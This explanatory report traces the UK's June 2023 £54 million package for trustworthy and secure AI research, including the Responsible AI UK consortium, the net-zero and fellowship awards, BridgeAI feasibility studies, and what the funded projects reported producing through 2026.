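# The UK government's £54 million package for trustworthy and secure AI research, June 2023

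## How the package came about and who announced it

On 14 June 2023 Chloe Smith, then the UK's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced £54 million for research on artificial intelligence (AI) in a speech at London Tech Week, an annual technology event. The government's stated aim was to make the technology "trustworthy and secure". The largest part, £31 million, went to Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), a consortium led by the University of Southampton that does its own research and distributes part of the money as smaller grants. The other £23 million paid for net-zero projects, two fellowships at the University of Oxford and feasibility studies in businesses. The government's press release of the same day, *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*, gives this breakdown.

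Smith was Technology Secretary from 28 April to 20 July 2023, covering the maternity leave of Michelle Donelan, who had held the post since 7 February, according to the UK government's official biography, *Chloe Smith*. Smith received a full appointment as Secretary of State, while Donelan became a "Minister on Leave" under a 2021 law on maternity allowances for ministers, according to the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2023). Smith left the government when Donelan returned. Donelan's own official page, the UK government's *The Rt Hon Michelle Donelan*, lists her as Secretary of State from February 2023 to July 2024 without a break, with the leave on a separate line, so it is easy to credit her with the June announcement, which she did not make.

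### The public bodies and the fund

Smith's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was only four months old. It oversees UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most government research grants. UKRI works through seven research councils, each covering its own disciplines, together with Research England and Innovate UK, which funds innovation in businesses. One of the councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), led on the Southampton award.

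Most of the money came from the Technology Missions Fund, a UKRI fund for a few technologies that the government considers critical. UKRI puts the fund at £320 million over the financial years 2022–23 to 2024–25, with £110 million for AI and the rest for engineering biology, quantum technologies and future telecommunications. The two Oxford fellowships belong to a separate scheme, the Turing AI fellowships. UKRI's announcement of the package, *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*, lists both funding sources.

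The UK government had announced the fund's first £250 million on 6 March 2023. UKRI's text from that week, which survives as the Henry Royce Institute's *UKRI announces £250m to secure the UK’s world-leading position* (2023), already includes "an overarching investment in responsible and trustworthy AI" among the uses of the £110 million. So for most of the £54 million, Smith was naming in June the recipients of money that the government had announced three months earlier.

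### The competition for the largest award

The Southampton award goes back further still, to at least November 2022, when UKRI completed an equality assessment of the planned competition. The University of Cambridge had included the call in its list of funding opportunities by 1 December, the date on its listing, *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2022). That listing has a closing date of 11 January 2023, while UKRI's full call, also titled *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, has 23 February. UKRI may have extended the deadline, or Cambridge may have listed the date for the short notice of intent that applicants had to send first.

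On either date, the call came out before DSIT existed. UKRI told applicants to involve the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and warned them that the money still needed approval from BEIS and the Treasury. The call also came before the Foundation Model Taskforce, a unit the government funded in April 2023 to work on the most capable general-purpose AI models. Smith described the package as complementing the Taskforce, but nobody can have designed the Southampton award for that purpose.

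In its equality assessment, UKRI traced the idea to an earlier review of its AI funding, talks with grant holders and the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), and a May 2022 workshop sponsored by EPSRC and the US National Science Foundation. A report by the same two funders had rated responsible AI the most important area for further academic research between the UK and the US. UKRI said three of its councils were already funding work on the subject, but in a "piecemeal" way.

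Its remedy was a single grant to a single "leadership team", whose job was as much to coordinate the field as to do research. The team would:

- commission research and training programmes, and publish white papers
- map the field and look for what was missing
- connect the AI projects that UKRI was already funding
- run public dialogues and advise on policy and standards

UKRI suggested splitting the initial money into roughly equal thirds, or a little over £8 million each on a £25 million grant. One would pay for the team and its own specified research, another for further research led by the consortium, and the last for small competitions open to the wider field. The winner would have to work closely with the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, neither of which was allowed to back a particular bid. An independent advisory board, including a UKRI representative, would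 meet at least every six months.

UKRI used "responsible and trustworthy AI" as a label for research on making AI fair, transparent, private, reliable and secure in the settings where people use it. The label was loose enough that one of the team's first tasks was to define it. The call did name some significant gaps, though. UKRI wanted technologies that:

- reflect human and societal values such as fairness
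- protect users' privacy and limit unjust or irrational bias
- are transparent, with explanations that the people affected can understand
- are reliable, robust, safe and secure

UKRI wrote in the call that methods to properly counter bias "do not yet exist". It said developers cannot simply correct a bias once businesses and people have adopted a system, so they have to deal with it at the outset.

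The call also had an economic purpose. Applicants had to support outcomes that included wider acceptance of AI across industry, more public trust and faster adoption. These fit a little awkwardly with the list of gaps. The call treats better systems and public acceptance as parts of one goal, and better systems may well earn more trust, but a programme could also raise acceptance without improving any system.

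To choose the winner, UKRI dropped its usual postal peer review. An interdisciplinary panel would read the applications (the main document ran to eight pages, two of them about the team) and discard the weaker ones. Two weeks later, an interview panel would question the lead applicant and up to four colleagues. Fit with the call and quality of the research counted most, followed by national importance, then the team's track record and management plans. In its equality assessment, UKRI recognised that interviews rule out anonymity and increase the risk of unconscious bias. It promised to brief panel members and said it would try to fill at least 30% of panel places with people of the under-represented gender.

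The terms favoured people who were already at the centre of publicly funded AI research. UKRI told applicants that a bid without links to several of its existing AI investments was unlikely to be competitive, and it allowed nobody to join more than two bids. This was reasonable because the job consisted largely of connecting those investments, but it put outsiders with a different idea of what the field needed at a disadvantage.

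Southampton's bid won, with Gopal Ramchurn, a professor in its School of Electronics and Computer Science, as leader. The start date was 1 May, 67 days after the February deadline, and UKRI ruled out any delay. UKRI seems to have kept to this. Reaction Magazine (2023), Southampton's research magazine, lists "Responsible AI UK" as a £31 million, 60-month award from EPSRC, among awards that the university's finance office logged between March and May 2023. The same list includes a £254,639 grant for plant breeding, which is Southampton's share of one of the net-zero projects in the package. So by the time Smith spoke, the university had already logged both awards, and under the terms of the call the larger one had been running for six weeks.

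### What the £31 million includes

UKRI's call offered a maximum of £25 million "at 80% full economic cost", rather than £31 million. The 80% rate probably explains the difference.

Full economic cost is the whole cost of a university project, including overheads such as buildings and administration. Applicants calculate it for every proposal. If they win, the research council pays 80% and the university has to find the balance from other resources, as UKRI's *Costs you can apply for* explains. A grant of £25 million therefore supports a project with a full cost of

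£25m ÷ 0.8 = £31.25m,

of which the universities and other host organisations contribute £6.25 million.

UKRI also fixed how much it would pay in each year. The second row below converts its figures to full economic cost.

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI pays (80%) | £4m | £6m | £5m | £5m | £5m | £25m |
| Full economic cost | £5m | £7.5m | £6.25m | £6.25m | £6.25m | £31.25m |
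| Possible extra from UKRI | – | £5m | – | – | – | £5m |

The extra £5 million depended on a plan that the winning team would write in its first six months. If UKRI approved the plan, its contribution would rise to £30 million and the full economic cost to £37.5 million.

The team could not move money between the first two years, which were also the last two years of the Technology Missions Fund. The rules on timing were looser for the final three years, but "due to the source of the funding", the money for those years was to go mainly to research within EPSRC's remit. This suggests the later £15 million was to come from EPSRC's own budget, although UKRI does not say so explicitly.

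The £31 million in the press release is probably the full economic cost of a £25 million grant. Six months before anyone announced an award, the University of Cambridge listing gave a "total budget" of £31.2 million beside the offer of £25 million at 80%. The extra £5 million is a poor explanation, since it would bring UKRI's payment to £30 million rather than £31 million, and the plan it depended on was not yet due in June 2023.

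There is some evidence on the other side. King's College London, a partner university, writes in *Responsible AI UK* that the Technology Missions Fund itself "has invested £31 million" in the programme. By January 2026 RAI UK was describing itself as a "£35 million UKRI investment". I would not rely heavily on either description, because King's may simply be repeating the headline figure, and £35 million is that figure plus the £4 million that the University of Southampton (2024) says UKRI committed in May 2024.

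Neither June announcement states the basis of the £31 million figure. The match suggests, but does not prove, that it includes the universities' own share.

If it does, the new public money in the package was closer to £48 million than £54 million, assuming the other parts are all UKRI's own payments. The universities' actual share may also be higher than a fifth. In *Understanding Low Levels of FEC Cost Recovery on UKRI grants*, Vorley, Roper and Nelles (2025) found that UK universities recover on average only about 70% of the full economic cost of such research, rather than the 80% expected under the rules.

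### The speech and the other measures of the day

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak opened London Tech Week on 12 June, and Technology Secretary Chloe Smith spoke two days later. She presented the £54 million as an investment in the country's "AI talent pipeline" and pointed out that the Southampton consortium reached across the whole UK. Computer Weekly's *Technology secretary Chloe Smith announces £54m package for AI* reports both remarks and describes the package as support for industry, although only £2 million of it went directly to businesses.

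In the same speech, Smith announced two other measures that are not part of the £54 million. One was a pilot programme, with up to £50 million of government money, for new ways of organising research with industry, philanthropic organisations and charities. The UK government said the programme was meant to let organisations try new research models in particular areas without the large start-up costs of a new institution. It was open to all fields, and the call for proposals was some weeks away.

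The other was the UK Geospatial Strategy 2030, a plan for wider use of location data, which the government published the next day. In SheCanCode's *When it comes to tech, the UK is fully open for business*, Smith's examples included a digital map of underground pipes and cables, and using anonymised data on population movements to help plan homes and transport. The strategy included AI as one of several technologies for handling such data, alongside satellite imaging.

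## The four parts of the £54 million

More than half of the £54 million went to one consortium. The sums below are UKRI's, and the last column gives each part's main purpose.

| Part | Amount | Share | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI UK (RAI UK) | £31m | 57% | Making AI trustworthy |
| 13 net-zero awards | £13m | 24% | Using AI to cut greenhouse gas emissions |
| Two Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowships | £8m | 15% | New AI methods for drugs, food and medical imaging, with some work on trust |
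| 42 feasibility studies in businesses (BridgeAI) | £2m | 4% | Tools for trustworthy AI, to speed up its adoption |

RAI UK's award fits the "trustworthy and secure" label best. Ramchurn, who leads the consortium, points out in The Engineer's *UKRI pledges £50m to develop ‘trustworthy’ AI* that an AI system can pass technical tests in a closed environment and still not win people's trust, for instance because it uses their personal data in ways they would not want.

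### Why reports give different totals

The Engineer gave the total as £50 million, one of several figures in circulation, and the government's own press release probably added to the confusion. Its main text mentions £31 million and "the remaining £13 million", which add up to only £44 million. The other £10 million, for the fellowships and the business studies, appears only in the notes for editors at the end.

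Two universities in the consortium gave the total as £52 million. Southampton did so on the day of the announcement, in *UK to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023), and Nottingham did so two weeks later, in *Nottingham researchers receive share of £31 million* (2023). The £2 million difference matches the funding for BridgeAI, so the universities may have worked from a version of the package that left it out.

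That doesn't explain the £50 million, since The Engineer describes the BridgeAI studies. Oxford used the same figure in *Oxford Professors awarded prestigious UKRI Turing AI World-Leading Fellowships*, while Times Higher Education's *Southampton to lead £31 million ethical AI research project* (2023) gives "more than £50 million". These figures are probably rounded.

### Net zero: 13 awards for seven projects

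There are seven net-zero projects, although the government and UKRI both refer to 13. The government's list has 13 awards to 12 universities (Imperial College London has two), and several of the awards share a project. The awards total £13.47 million, which would bring the whole package to nearly £54.5 million.

| Project | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (CO2) capture and storage | Heriot-Watt £1,790,578; Imperial £762,325 | £2.55m |
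| Digital twins for land management | Leicester £2,492,148 | £2.49m |
| Real-time models of energy and transport systems | Imperial £1.4m; Oxford £265,915; Cambridge £265,537; Edinburgh £245,757 | £2.18m |
| Virtual power plants | Durham £1,845,327 | £1.85m |
| Decisions on where to plant woodland | Exeter £1,669,406 | £1.67m |
| Flexible biogas production | Surrey £1,436,523 | £1.44m |
| Selecting and breeding miscanthus, a biofuel crop | Lincoln £534,887; Aberystwyth £502,950; Southampton £254,638 | £1.29m |

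The grant numbers support this. Imperial College London's *AI for Net Zero*, a white paper from the energy and transport team, lists four grant numbers for one project. The carbon capture team lists two for its project, ECO-AI, on its website, *Enabling CO2 capture and storage using AI*. EPSRC, the research council in charge, had expected "up to six research projects", according to its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2022).

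All seven projects had fixed dates, from 1 May 2023 to 31 March 2025, and UKRI would pay 80% of each project's full economic cost, up to £2.5 million (University of Cambridge, *Artificial intelligence research to enable UK’s net zero target*, 2022). So, like RAI UK's award, they were due to start well before Smith's speech. Envirotec's *Project will use AI to boost CCUS efficiency* (2023) had already reported on ECO-AI on 26 May.

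Envirotec called ECO-AI a £3 million project, while Heriot-Watt puts UKRI's funding at £2.5 million. The 80% rule would produce a gap of about that size. If the rule does explain the gap, the sums in the government's list are what UKRI pays, whereas the £31 million for RAI UK probably includes the universities' share.

EPSRC described the aim of the call as research that uses AI methods, or develops new ones, to help reach net zero. Because the projects apply AI to a separate goal, they deal with trustworthiness only where their work requires it.

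**Leicester's digital twins.** The largest single award was for digital twins of farmland. A digital twin is a computer model of a real system that keeps updating from new measurements, so people can test decisions on it first. In *Self-Learning Digital Twins Transform Sustainable Land Management*, the project's leader, Heiko Balzter, attributes around 7% of the UK's net greenhouse gas emissions to beef and dairy farming and around 4% to drained peatland. Many farmers don't want to give up production in return for government payments, so the team is looking for ways to cut emissions from land that stays in use.

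For peatland, the Leicester researchers combine a simulation of crops and soil with satellite images, climate data and readings from towers that measure the CO2 passing between a field and the air. Machine-learning models then estimate each field's emissions, and the team can produce a new map every week or two. One cultivated field in the Fens, in eastern England, was losing 760 grams of carbon per square metre a year, or about 28 tonnes of CO2 per hectare. A farmer or official can change the crop, the sowing date or the depth of the water table in the model and see the likely effect.

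The "self-learning" part deals with the tendency of such models to go out of date unless somebody retrains them. The software regularly compares its predictions with new measurements. If they have drifted apart, it works out changes to its models, which a human supervisor can check before they are applied.

Loughborough University, a partner in the project, built a second twin for livestock. It estimates methane and ammonia emissions and milk yield from factors such as feed and pasture management. It also includes explainable AI, techniques that show which factors lie behind a prediction, which is the project's clearest overlap with trustworthy AI. Balzter calls both twins prototypes and gives no figures for their accuracy or for emissions avoided on a working farm.

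In *AI breakthrough accelerates carbon capture and storage*, Heriot-Watt University reports that ECO-AI's simulators cut the time for modelling carbon capture and storage from 100 days to 24 hours. In the project's grant record, UKRI's *Enabling CO2 capture and storage using AI*, Imperial's researchers say they have built tools to search for solvents that capture CO2 with less energy and to predict how the gas will behave underground. They also say that several companies are testing their methods for choosing storage sites. All these results are reported by the project's own teams, but they have published papers and open-source software that others can check.

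**Durham's virtual power plant.** A virtual power plant is software that manages many small energy sources, such as solar panels, batteries and electric cars, as if they were one power station. Over a million UK homes have solar panels, and there could be tens of millions of such devices on the grid by 2050. Network operators can't monitor most of them well, and power now flows in both directions. Durham's project uses physics-informed AI, which combines data with known physical laws, so that operators can manage the devices together and keep the grid working through storms and heatwaves. Durham University's *Durham researchers awarded new funding to harness the power of artificial intelligence* (2023) mentions 11 industrial partners, including Siemens.

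UKRI's grant record, *Virtual Power Plant with Artificial Intelligence for Resilience and Decarbonisation (VPP-WARD)*, lists mostly talks, seminars and publicity as outcomes, plus written evidence to a parliamentary committee. The entries stop in 2024, before the project was due to end, so they are poor evidence of whether the software works.

In another project, Imperial's team and its partners planned digital twins for wind energy, hydrogen and road transport, according to UKRI's *Real-time digital optimisation and decision making for energy and transport systems*. Exeter's researchers are developing tools to help decide where to plant new woodland, with a government target of half a million hectares of trees in mind, according to the University of Exeter's *ADD-TREES*.

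### The two Oxford fellowships

Michael Bronstein, a computer scientist, works on machine learning for data with a shape or a network structure. A molecule has both, and researchers can represent it as a graph, with atoms as points and chemical bonds as links. A graph neural network passes information along the links, so after a few rounds its description of each atom also reflects the atoms nearby. It then combines the descriptions to predict a property of the whole molecule, such as whether it will bind to a certain protein. The geometric side of the work builds known facts into the model. For example, rotating a molecule doesn't change its chemistry, and a model with that built in doesn't have to learn it from examples.

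Bronstein planned to develop a new mathematical framework for these methods, drawing on ideas from physics, and wanted to use it to design drugs and map the little-known active ingredients in food. This is basic AI research. Better mathematics may make models more reliable, but the government doesn't list trustworthiness among the fellowship's research areas.

The first fellowship listed is for Alison Noble, a biomedical engineer who works on medical imaging, especially ultrasound. Noble's team applies machine learning to video and other sensor data from clinicians at work, to build models of human skill. The University of Oxford's *Turing AI World Leading Research Fellowship* describes the aim as AI that can assess and add to that skill, with the clinician and the machine sharing the decision. UKRI's summary also includes the ethics and explainability of such systems. The work also covers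 federated learning, in which hospitals train a model together without pooling their patients' data. I'd count this fellowship as partly about trustworthy AI, within one field of medicine.

There is little to report on results yet, as both grants date from October 2023 and Noble's runs for five years. *World-leading researchers named as Turing AI fellows*, UKRI's announcement of the next three fellows, gives examples of earlier fellows' achievements, all from the group appointed in 2021. Bronstein has since become founding scientific director for AI at the Aithyra Institute in Vienna while keeping his Oxford chair, according to the University of Oxford's *Michael Bronstein*. This is a little at odds with the scheme's aim of attracting leading researchers to the UK and keeping them there.

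The £8 million was not new, and it was separate from the £46 million for Turing fellowships that the government mentions in the same press release. The £46 million dates back to the 2018 Budget, according to UKRI's *New Turing AI fellows to deliver world class AI research*. In October 2021 Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, promised to expand the scheme, according to Times Higher Education's *Rishi Sunak unveils £34 million for AI research and bursaries* (2021). UKRI's *Second call for global AI leaders to launch* then offered up to £20 million over two rounds, with fellows starting in October 2023 and October 2024. The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* places Bronstein and Noble in the first round.

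The government probably announced the money in between as well. In March 2023, *Plan to forge a better Britain through science and technology unveiled* promised £8 million "to find the next generation of AI leaders" and described it as new. The sum and purpose match, although the announcement doesn't name the fellowships. If it is the same money, June was at least the third time ministers had announced it.

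### The BridgeAI studies

BridgeAI is Innovate UK's programme to get more companies using AI. It began in April 2023 and focuses on construction, transport, the creative industries, and farming and food. The 42 studies came from a competition that opened in December 2022. Innovate UK's *Accelerating trustworthy AI* gives the competition's terms.

The grants were small, between £25,000 and £50,000, and the work could last at most three months. Applicants were due to hear by 10 March 2023, start by 1 May and finish by 31 July. By the time Smith announced the studies, many of them must have been about half finished.

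UKRI wanted tools that help people assess an AI system's fairness, transparency, explainability, safety, privacy and security, among other things. The £2 million paid for each business to work out whether its idea was feasible, write a technical report and assemble a consortium for the next stage, but it was not enough to build the tools. Each consortium had to include at least two smaller companies that would use the product, a research organisation and a large organisation. The studies were about trustworthiness, but the stated aim was to speed up AI adoption by removing bottlenecks in its development and deployment.

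The next stage was worth £19 million, which is not part of the £54 million. Donelan, back from leave, announced the 21 winners in February 2024. Each project was to last a year and cost between £700,000 and £1.2 million. UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI* lists them all, and going by their titles they fall into three groups:

- **Checking or correcting AI systems (8):** Etiq AI, nquiringminds, Algomo, RAIQC, Holistic AI, Wyser, Aival and Newton's Tree
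- **AI products for a particular use (10):** Visualist Technologies, Glideology, Robok, AI for Global Goals, The Data Analysis Bureau, Block Dox, Eolas Insight, Stratiphy, Advanced Infrastructure Technology and Direk
- **Unclear from the title (3):** Habitat Learn, Thema AI and All Street Research

The first group is close to what UKRI had described. Aival, for example, was to develop software that lets radiology staff test commercial AI products at their own hospital, and Algomo was to work on false statements by customer service chatbots. In the second group, trustworthiness is more a feature of the product than its purpose. Visualist was making an explainable AI assistant for interior designers, and Direk was making a system that recommends ways to save energy.

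Innovate UK's *BridgeAI one year on* (2024) gives slightly different figures, with 43 studies rather than 42 and £21 million rather than £19 million for the 21 projects. The £21 million probably covers both stages, in which case the £2 million for the first stage appears twice.

By March 2026 BridgeAI had supported more than 5,000 organisations and over 820 AI projects, according to Innovate UK (2026). These totals cover the whole programme, which had committed £60 million by its first anniversary. They measure how many businesses took up AI or got help with it, not whether the tools from this competition made any system fairer or safer.

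## What Responsible AI UK did with its award, 2023 to 2026

Within about a year of starting in May 2023, RAI UK had committed some £15 million to 23 projects involving 28 UK universities, according to *Vision to Reality*, its annual report for 2023–24. Three large projects received £10.5 million of that. They cover AI in policing and the courts, audits of AI by non-specialists, and the limits of language models in medicine and law.

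### A team from an earlier programme

Gopal Ramchurn runs RAI UK from Southampton as chief executive. Gina Neff of Cambridge, who studies the social effects of technology, is deputy, and Matt Jones of Swansea is chief operating officer. King's College London lists the other partners as University College London, Queen's University Belfast, Nottingham, Glasgow and King's itself, so the partnership includes universities from all four UK nations.

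King's College London received £5 million, about a sixth of Responsible AI UK's award, according to the university's *King's awarded £5m UKRI funding for AI research* (2023). Kate Devlin of the Department of Digital Humanities leads King's part of the programme, and other King's staff have leading roles in its work on skills, policy and healthcare.

Several of RAI UK's leaders came from the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, an earlier UKRI programme on robots and other systems that act with some independence. Ramchurn directed the Hub, and Devlin ran its advocacy and engagement. Joel Fischer of Nottingham was its research director and became RAI UK's first head of research. In April 2023, just before RAI UK began, the Hub commissioned several projects to help the new consortium start quickly. In one, researchers studied whether people would act on legal advice from a large language model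 (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

This is roughly what one would expect from a competition that favoured people with links to UKRI's existing AI programmes. It saved time, but it also meant RAI UK partly continued work UKRI was already paying for.

### Where the money went

RAI UK held open meetings in London, Belfast, Cardiff and Glasgow, and 22 smaller roundtables, before it settled the themes of its largest funding call. Meanwhile, it opened two quicker calls. The Impact Accelerator was for existing research close to practical use. The other call offered £1 million in awards of £20,000 to £100,000 for partnerships with research organisations abroad, according to RAI UK (2023).

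| Scheme | Call opened | Projects began | Projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Accelerator | July 2023 | December 2023 | 7 | about £1.7m (estimate) |
| International Partnerships | July 2023 | February 2024 | 11 | up to £1m |
| Keystone projects | November 2023 | May 2024 | 3 | £10.5m |
| Satellite projects | – | April 2024 | 2 | £1.4m |
| Skills projects | April 2024 | September 2024 | 6 | – |
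| Collaboration grants | – | announced January 2026 | 11 | just under £200,000 |

The Impact Accelerator figure is the difference between the £14.6 million RAI UK reports for its first-year grants and the total of about £12.9 million for the other three schemes that had started by May 2024.

Competition was stiff. RAI UK received more than 370 applications in its first year, 78 of them for the 11 international partnerships.

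The keystone call came out on 30 November 2023 and gave applicants 15 days to register their interest. RAI UK's *Keystone Projects* (2023) sets out the terms. The organisation's own investigators could not lead a bid or charge their time to it, but they could join one as co-leads or advisers. RAI UK's leaders sat on the selection panels with outsiders. Each winning team had to keep 20% of its money and researchers' time for joint work, to be decided later, with other AI programmes.

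The call offered up to £10 million for three to five projects of £2 million to £3.5 million each. RAI UK chose three, all at or near the maximum, so the total came to £10.5 million.

In May 2024 UKRI announced the keystone awards as part of a £12 million package. The rest was £750,000 for a "satellite" project on public views of AI and £650,000 for another on how responsible AI could raise productivity. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* mentions an additional £4 million from the Technology Missions Fund for the keystones and satellites. The satellites account for £1.4 million of it. It is less clear where the other £2.6 million went, because UKRI also says the keystones' £10.5 million came from its initial allocation to RAI UK.

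Adding the £4 million to the £31 million gives RAI UK's later figure of £35 million. The £4 million may be the optional extra for 2024–25 in UKRI's original call, since the year and the fund both match, but UKRI does not say so. The £31 million probably includes the universities' own share of the costs. If so, the £35 million combines a figure that includes that share with one that does not, and UKRI's payments come to about £29 million.

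RAI UK's first annual report gives three totals for the money it passed on: £14.6 million, "over £15m" and "over £17 million". The skills projects may explain part of the gap, since RAI UK had chosen them by then but they had not started. RAI UK still used the £17 million figure when it announced the collaboration grants in January 2026, so it is probably standard wording and not a running total.

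UKRI's suggested three-way split would leave about £16.7 million for projects beyond the core team's own, and RAI UK's totals are close to this. UKRI meant half of that sum for small competitions, whereas RAI UK put most of what it gave out into three big grants. Grants of that size can keep a team together for years, but they also make the programme's results depend heavily on three projects.

The consortium's own research is smaller in scale. Fifteen early-career researchers joined in the first year, and they design projects at "sandpits", intensive workshops where people from different fields form teams. One of these projects, at Nottingham, collected 36 responses about AI from artists and other creative workers and used them to commission new artworks.

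### PROBabLE Futures: AI in policing and the courts

Marion Oswald of Northumbria University leads this project, which received nearly £3.5 million. It deals with AI tools that output a likelihood, such as facial recognition and software that predicts offending.

If cameras scan 10,000 people, one of whom is wanted by the police, and the software wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent people, it will flag about ten innocent people as well as the wanted one. Each alert is then about 90% likely to be wrong. An officer who knows this can treat an alert as a reason to check someone's identity, but a prosecutor or juror who hears only that "the system identified the suspect" may take it for proof. Oswald is concerned that the tools take in data at one point in the justice system and affect people's lives at another, so "a miscarriage of justice is only a matter of time".

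The researchers study the whole criminal justice process, from policing through prosecution and trial to sentencing and probation. They examine the tools police forces use and whether safeguards such as independent scrutiny panels work. They have also gathered mock-trial studies, in which volunteers decide a staged case, to see how uncertain AI evidence affects verdicts. RAI UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes this as the first international collection of its kind.

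The main finding so far is that the uncertainty in an AI output tends to get lost or misread as it passes from one part of the system to the next. The team has used this finding to write several policy briefs and a checklist for police forces, and has given evidence to the Ministry of Justice, the College of Policing and the police inspectorate, among others. RAI UK credits the project with "the evidence base necessary to prevent miscarriages of justice", which seems premature, since it doesn't say how often the problem occurs or whether the checklist has changed what any force does.

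### PHAWM: audits by people without technical training

Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow leads PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies). The project has £3.5 million, 31 researchers at seven universities and 28 outside partners, including Microsoft and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

Auditing an AI system means checking systematically whether it makes damaging mistakes or treats some people unfairly. Specialists normally do this. Stumpf's team wants patients, teachers, librarians and others who know the setting to be able to do it too, using a "workbench" of software and a method that lays down who carries out each audit, when and how. The team is working on four uses of AI:

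- **Health:** predicting which patients will return to hospital, and identifying children with insecure attachment to their carers
- **Media:** fairness in a search engine, and detecting hate speech
- **Cultural heritage:** generative AI applied to historical collections
- **Collaborative writing:** Wikipedia articles on health in languages with little online material

The researchers began by asking future users what they would need. For the health cases, 17 patients, teachers and parents took part in three-hour workshops, where they discussed what information an auditor needs, defined ways to measure harm and commented on mock-ups. Separately, 96 people who work in cultural heritage took part in six workshops and two evaluation sessions. Both groups preferred "event" to "harm" because they wanted an audit to cover good outcomes as well as risks. This choice affects what people are asked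 to record in the software.

The team released the first version of the workbench by October 2025, with open code, and has recruited an auditing group of 210 people. It hopes organisations will be able to use these audits as evidence that they comply with AI regulation.

The workshops are a sensible way to design such a tool, but they can't show that it works. To test this, the team would need to have non-specialists and specialists audit the same systems and compare their findings. Testing matters particularly for certification, because an audit that misses serious faults could make a bad system appear sound. RAI UK had not reported such a comparison by the end of 2025.

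### AdSoLve: language models in medicine and law

AdSoLve received around £3.5 million to work out where LLMs fall short in medicine and law, and how to test them. LLMs are already used in both fields. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London, who leads the project, points out that UK judges may use them to summarise cases and that services answering the public's medical questions are coming into use.

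Its main product is a set of benchmarks (standard tasks with a way of scoring the answers) and criteria for responsible use. The researchers develop them with people who work in the two fields. They are meant to let a company or charity assess its own system before using it, with checks for bias and for whether the system can explain its answers.

RAI UK says three NHS trusts piloted the toolkit from AdSoLve, one of the three keystone projects. It reports a 15% reduction in "identified demographic bias" in diagnostic AI tools and a 20% rise in clinicians' confidence in AI-generated insights. It also says the toolkit is being considered for national guidelines on buying AI for healthcare.

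These figures need much more detail before anyone relies on them. RAI UK doesn't name the diagnostic tools, explain how the team measured bias, or say how much bias there was at the start. A 15% reduction could be a fall from 2,000 biased results to 1,700 or from 20 to 17, and the smaller fall could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is also hard to interpret, because more trust in the tools would be bad if they don't deserve it.

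### Results from the smaller projects

Some of the cheaper projects have produced results that are easier to check. Andrew McStay's team at Bangor University contributed to an international technical standard on AI that imitates empathy, which the engineering body IEEE published in 2024. Judy Robertson's team at the University of Edinburgh wrote a handbook on teaching about AI and posted it to every secondary school in Scotland in August 2025. The Open University put eight free courses on AI and law online. They have had more than 56,000 views, though this figure doesn't measure how many people finished a course.

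Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University drew up 12 principles of accountability for police use of AI, with guidance on applying them. Five police forces were reviewing the guidance in 2025. The satellite project on public views, led from the University of Sheffield, reviewed over 300 studies of attitudes to AI and surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about listening to the public. It also set up a fund of up to £195,000 for four projects with groups such as platform workers and asylum seekers.

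### What the output figures show

By August 2025 researchers in the programme had reported 157 publications, 36 influences on policy, 103 collaborations and 432 engagement activities in Researchfish, an online system for reporting the results of grants. They had also entered £1.9 million of further funding, while RAI UK's estimate of the total is "at least £3 million". RAI UK doesn't explain the difference. Some of the money may have arrived after the August count, or researchers may not have entered all of it.

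The counts are decent evidence of activity but little evidence of quality or effect. A paper counts the same whether it changes its field or nobody reads it, and an "influence on policy" can be anything from contributing to a consultation to changing a rule. There is also no baseline to compare the numbers with. Many of these researchers already worked on responsible AI and would have published papers and advised officials anyway, perhaps with other funding.

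Coordinating the field was a large part of the job UKRI had advertised. In September 2025, RAI UK and two other UKRI research hubs held the first UK AI Research Symposium, which brought together 340 people from 59 institutions. RAI UK also searched for UK training in responsible AI and found 250 resources, many of which used "responsible AI" as a keyword but taught only technical topics.

In *Shaping responsible innovation through AI*, Chen, Acur and colleagues (2026) examined 3,287 UKRI-funded social science projects that involve AI. They found that attention to privacy, transparency and fairness was growing but very uneven across projects, and they proposed a framework that UKRI could use to assess it. They did not evaluate RAI UK, so the findings show how much work remained across UKRI's wider portfolio but do not measure the consortium's performance.

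Neither UKRI nor anyone else seems to have published an evaluation of RAI UK or of the Technology Missions Fund's spending on AI. Most of what is known about the results therefore comes from RAI UK and the teams it funds.

### Evidence to Parliament

In July 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, opened an inquiry into AI regulation. RAI UK sent written evidence, and the policing team sent its own, *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to the Call for Evidence* (Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald, 2025). Sarah Kiden, a research fellow at RAI UK, appeared before the committee on 29 October with two other witnesses. Computer Weekly summed up the expert witnesses' evidence to the inquiry in the headline *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*.

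In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also wanted those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for doing so, and criticised large developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

Some of this is close to what RAI UK had asked for. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI Written Evidence* recommends clear liability rules where several parties are involved, and regulation that starts at the design stage. It also recommends separate rules for safety-critical fields such as healthcare and aviation. This differs in emphasis from the committee's single regulator, though a country could have both.

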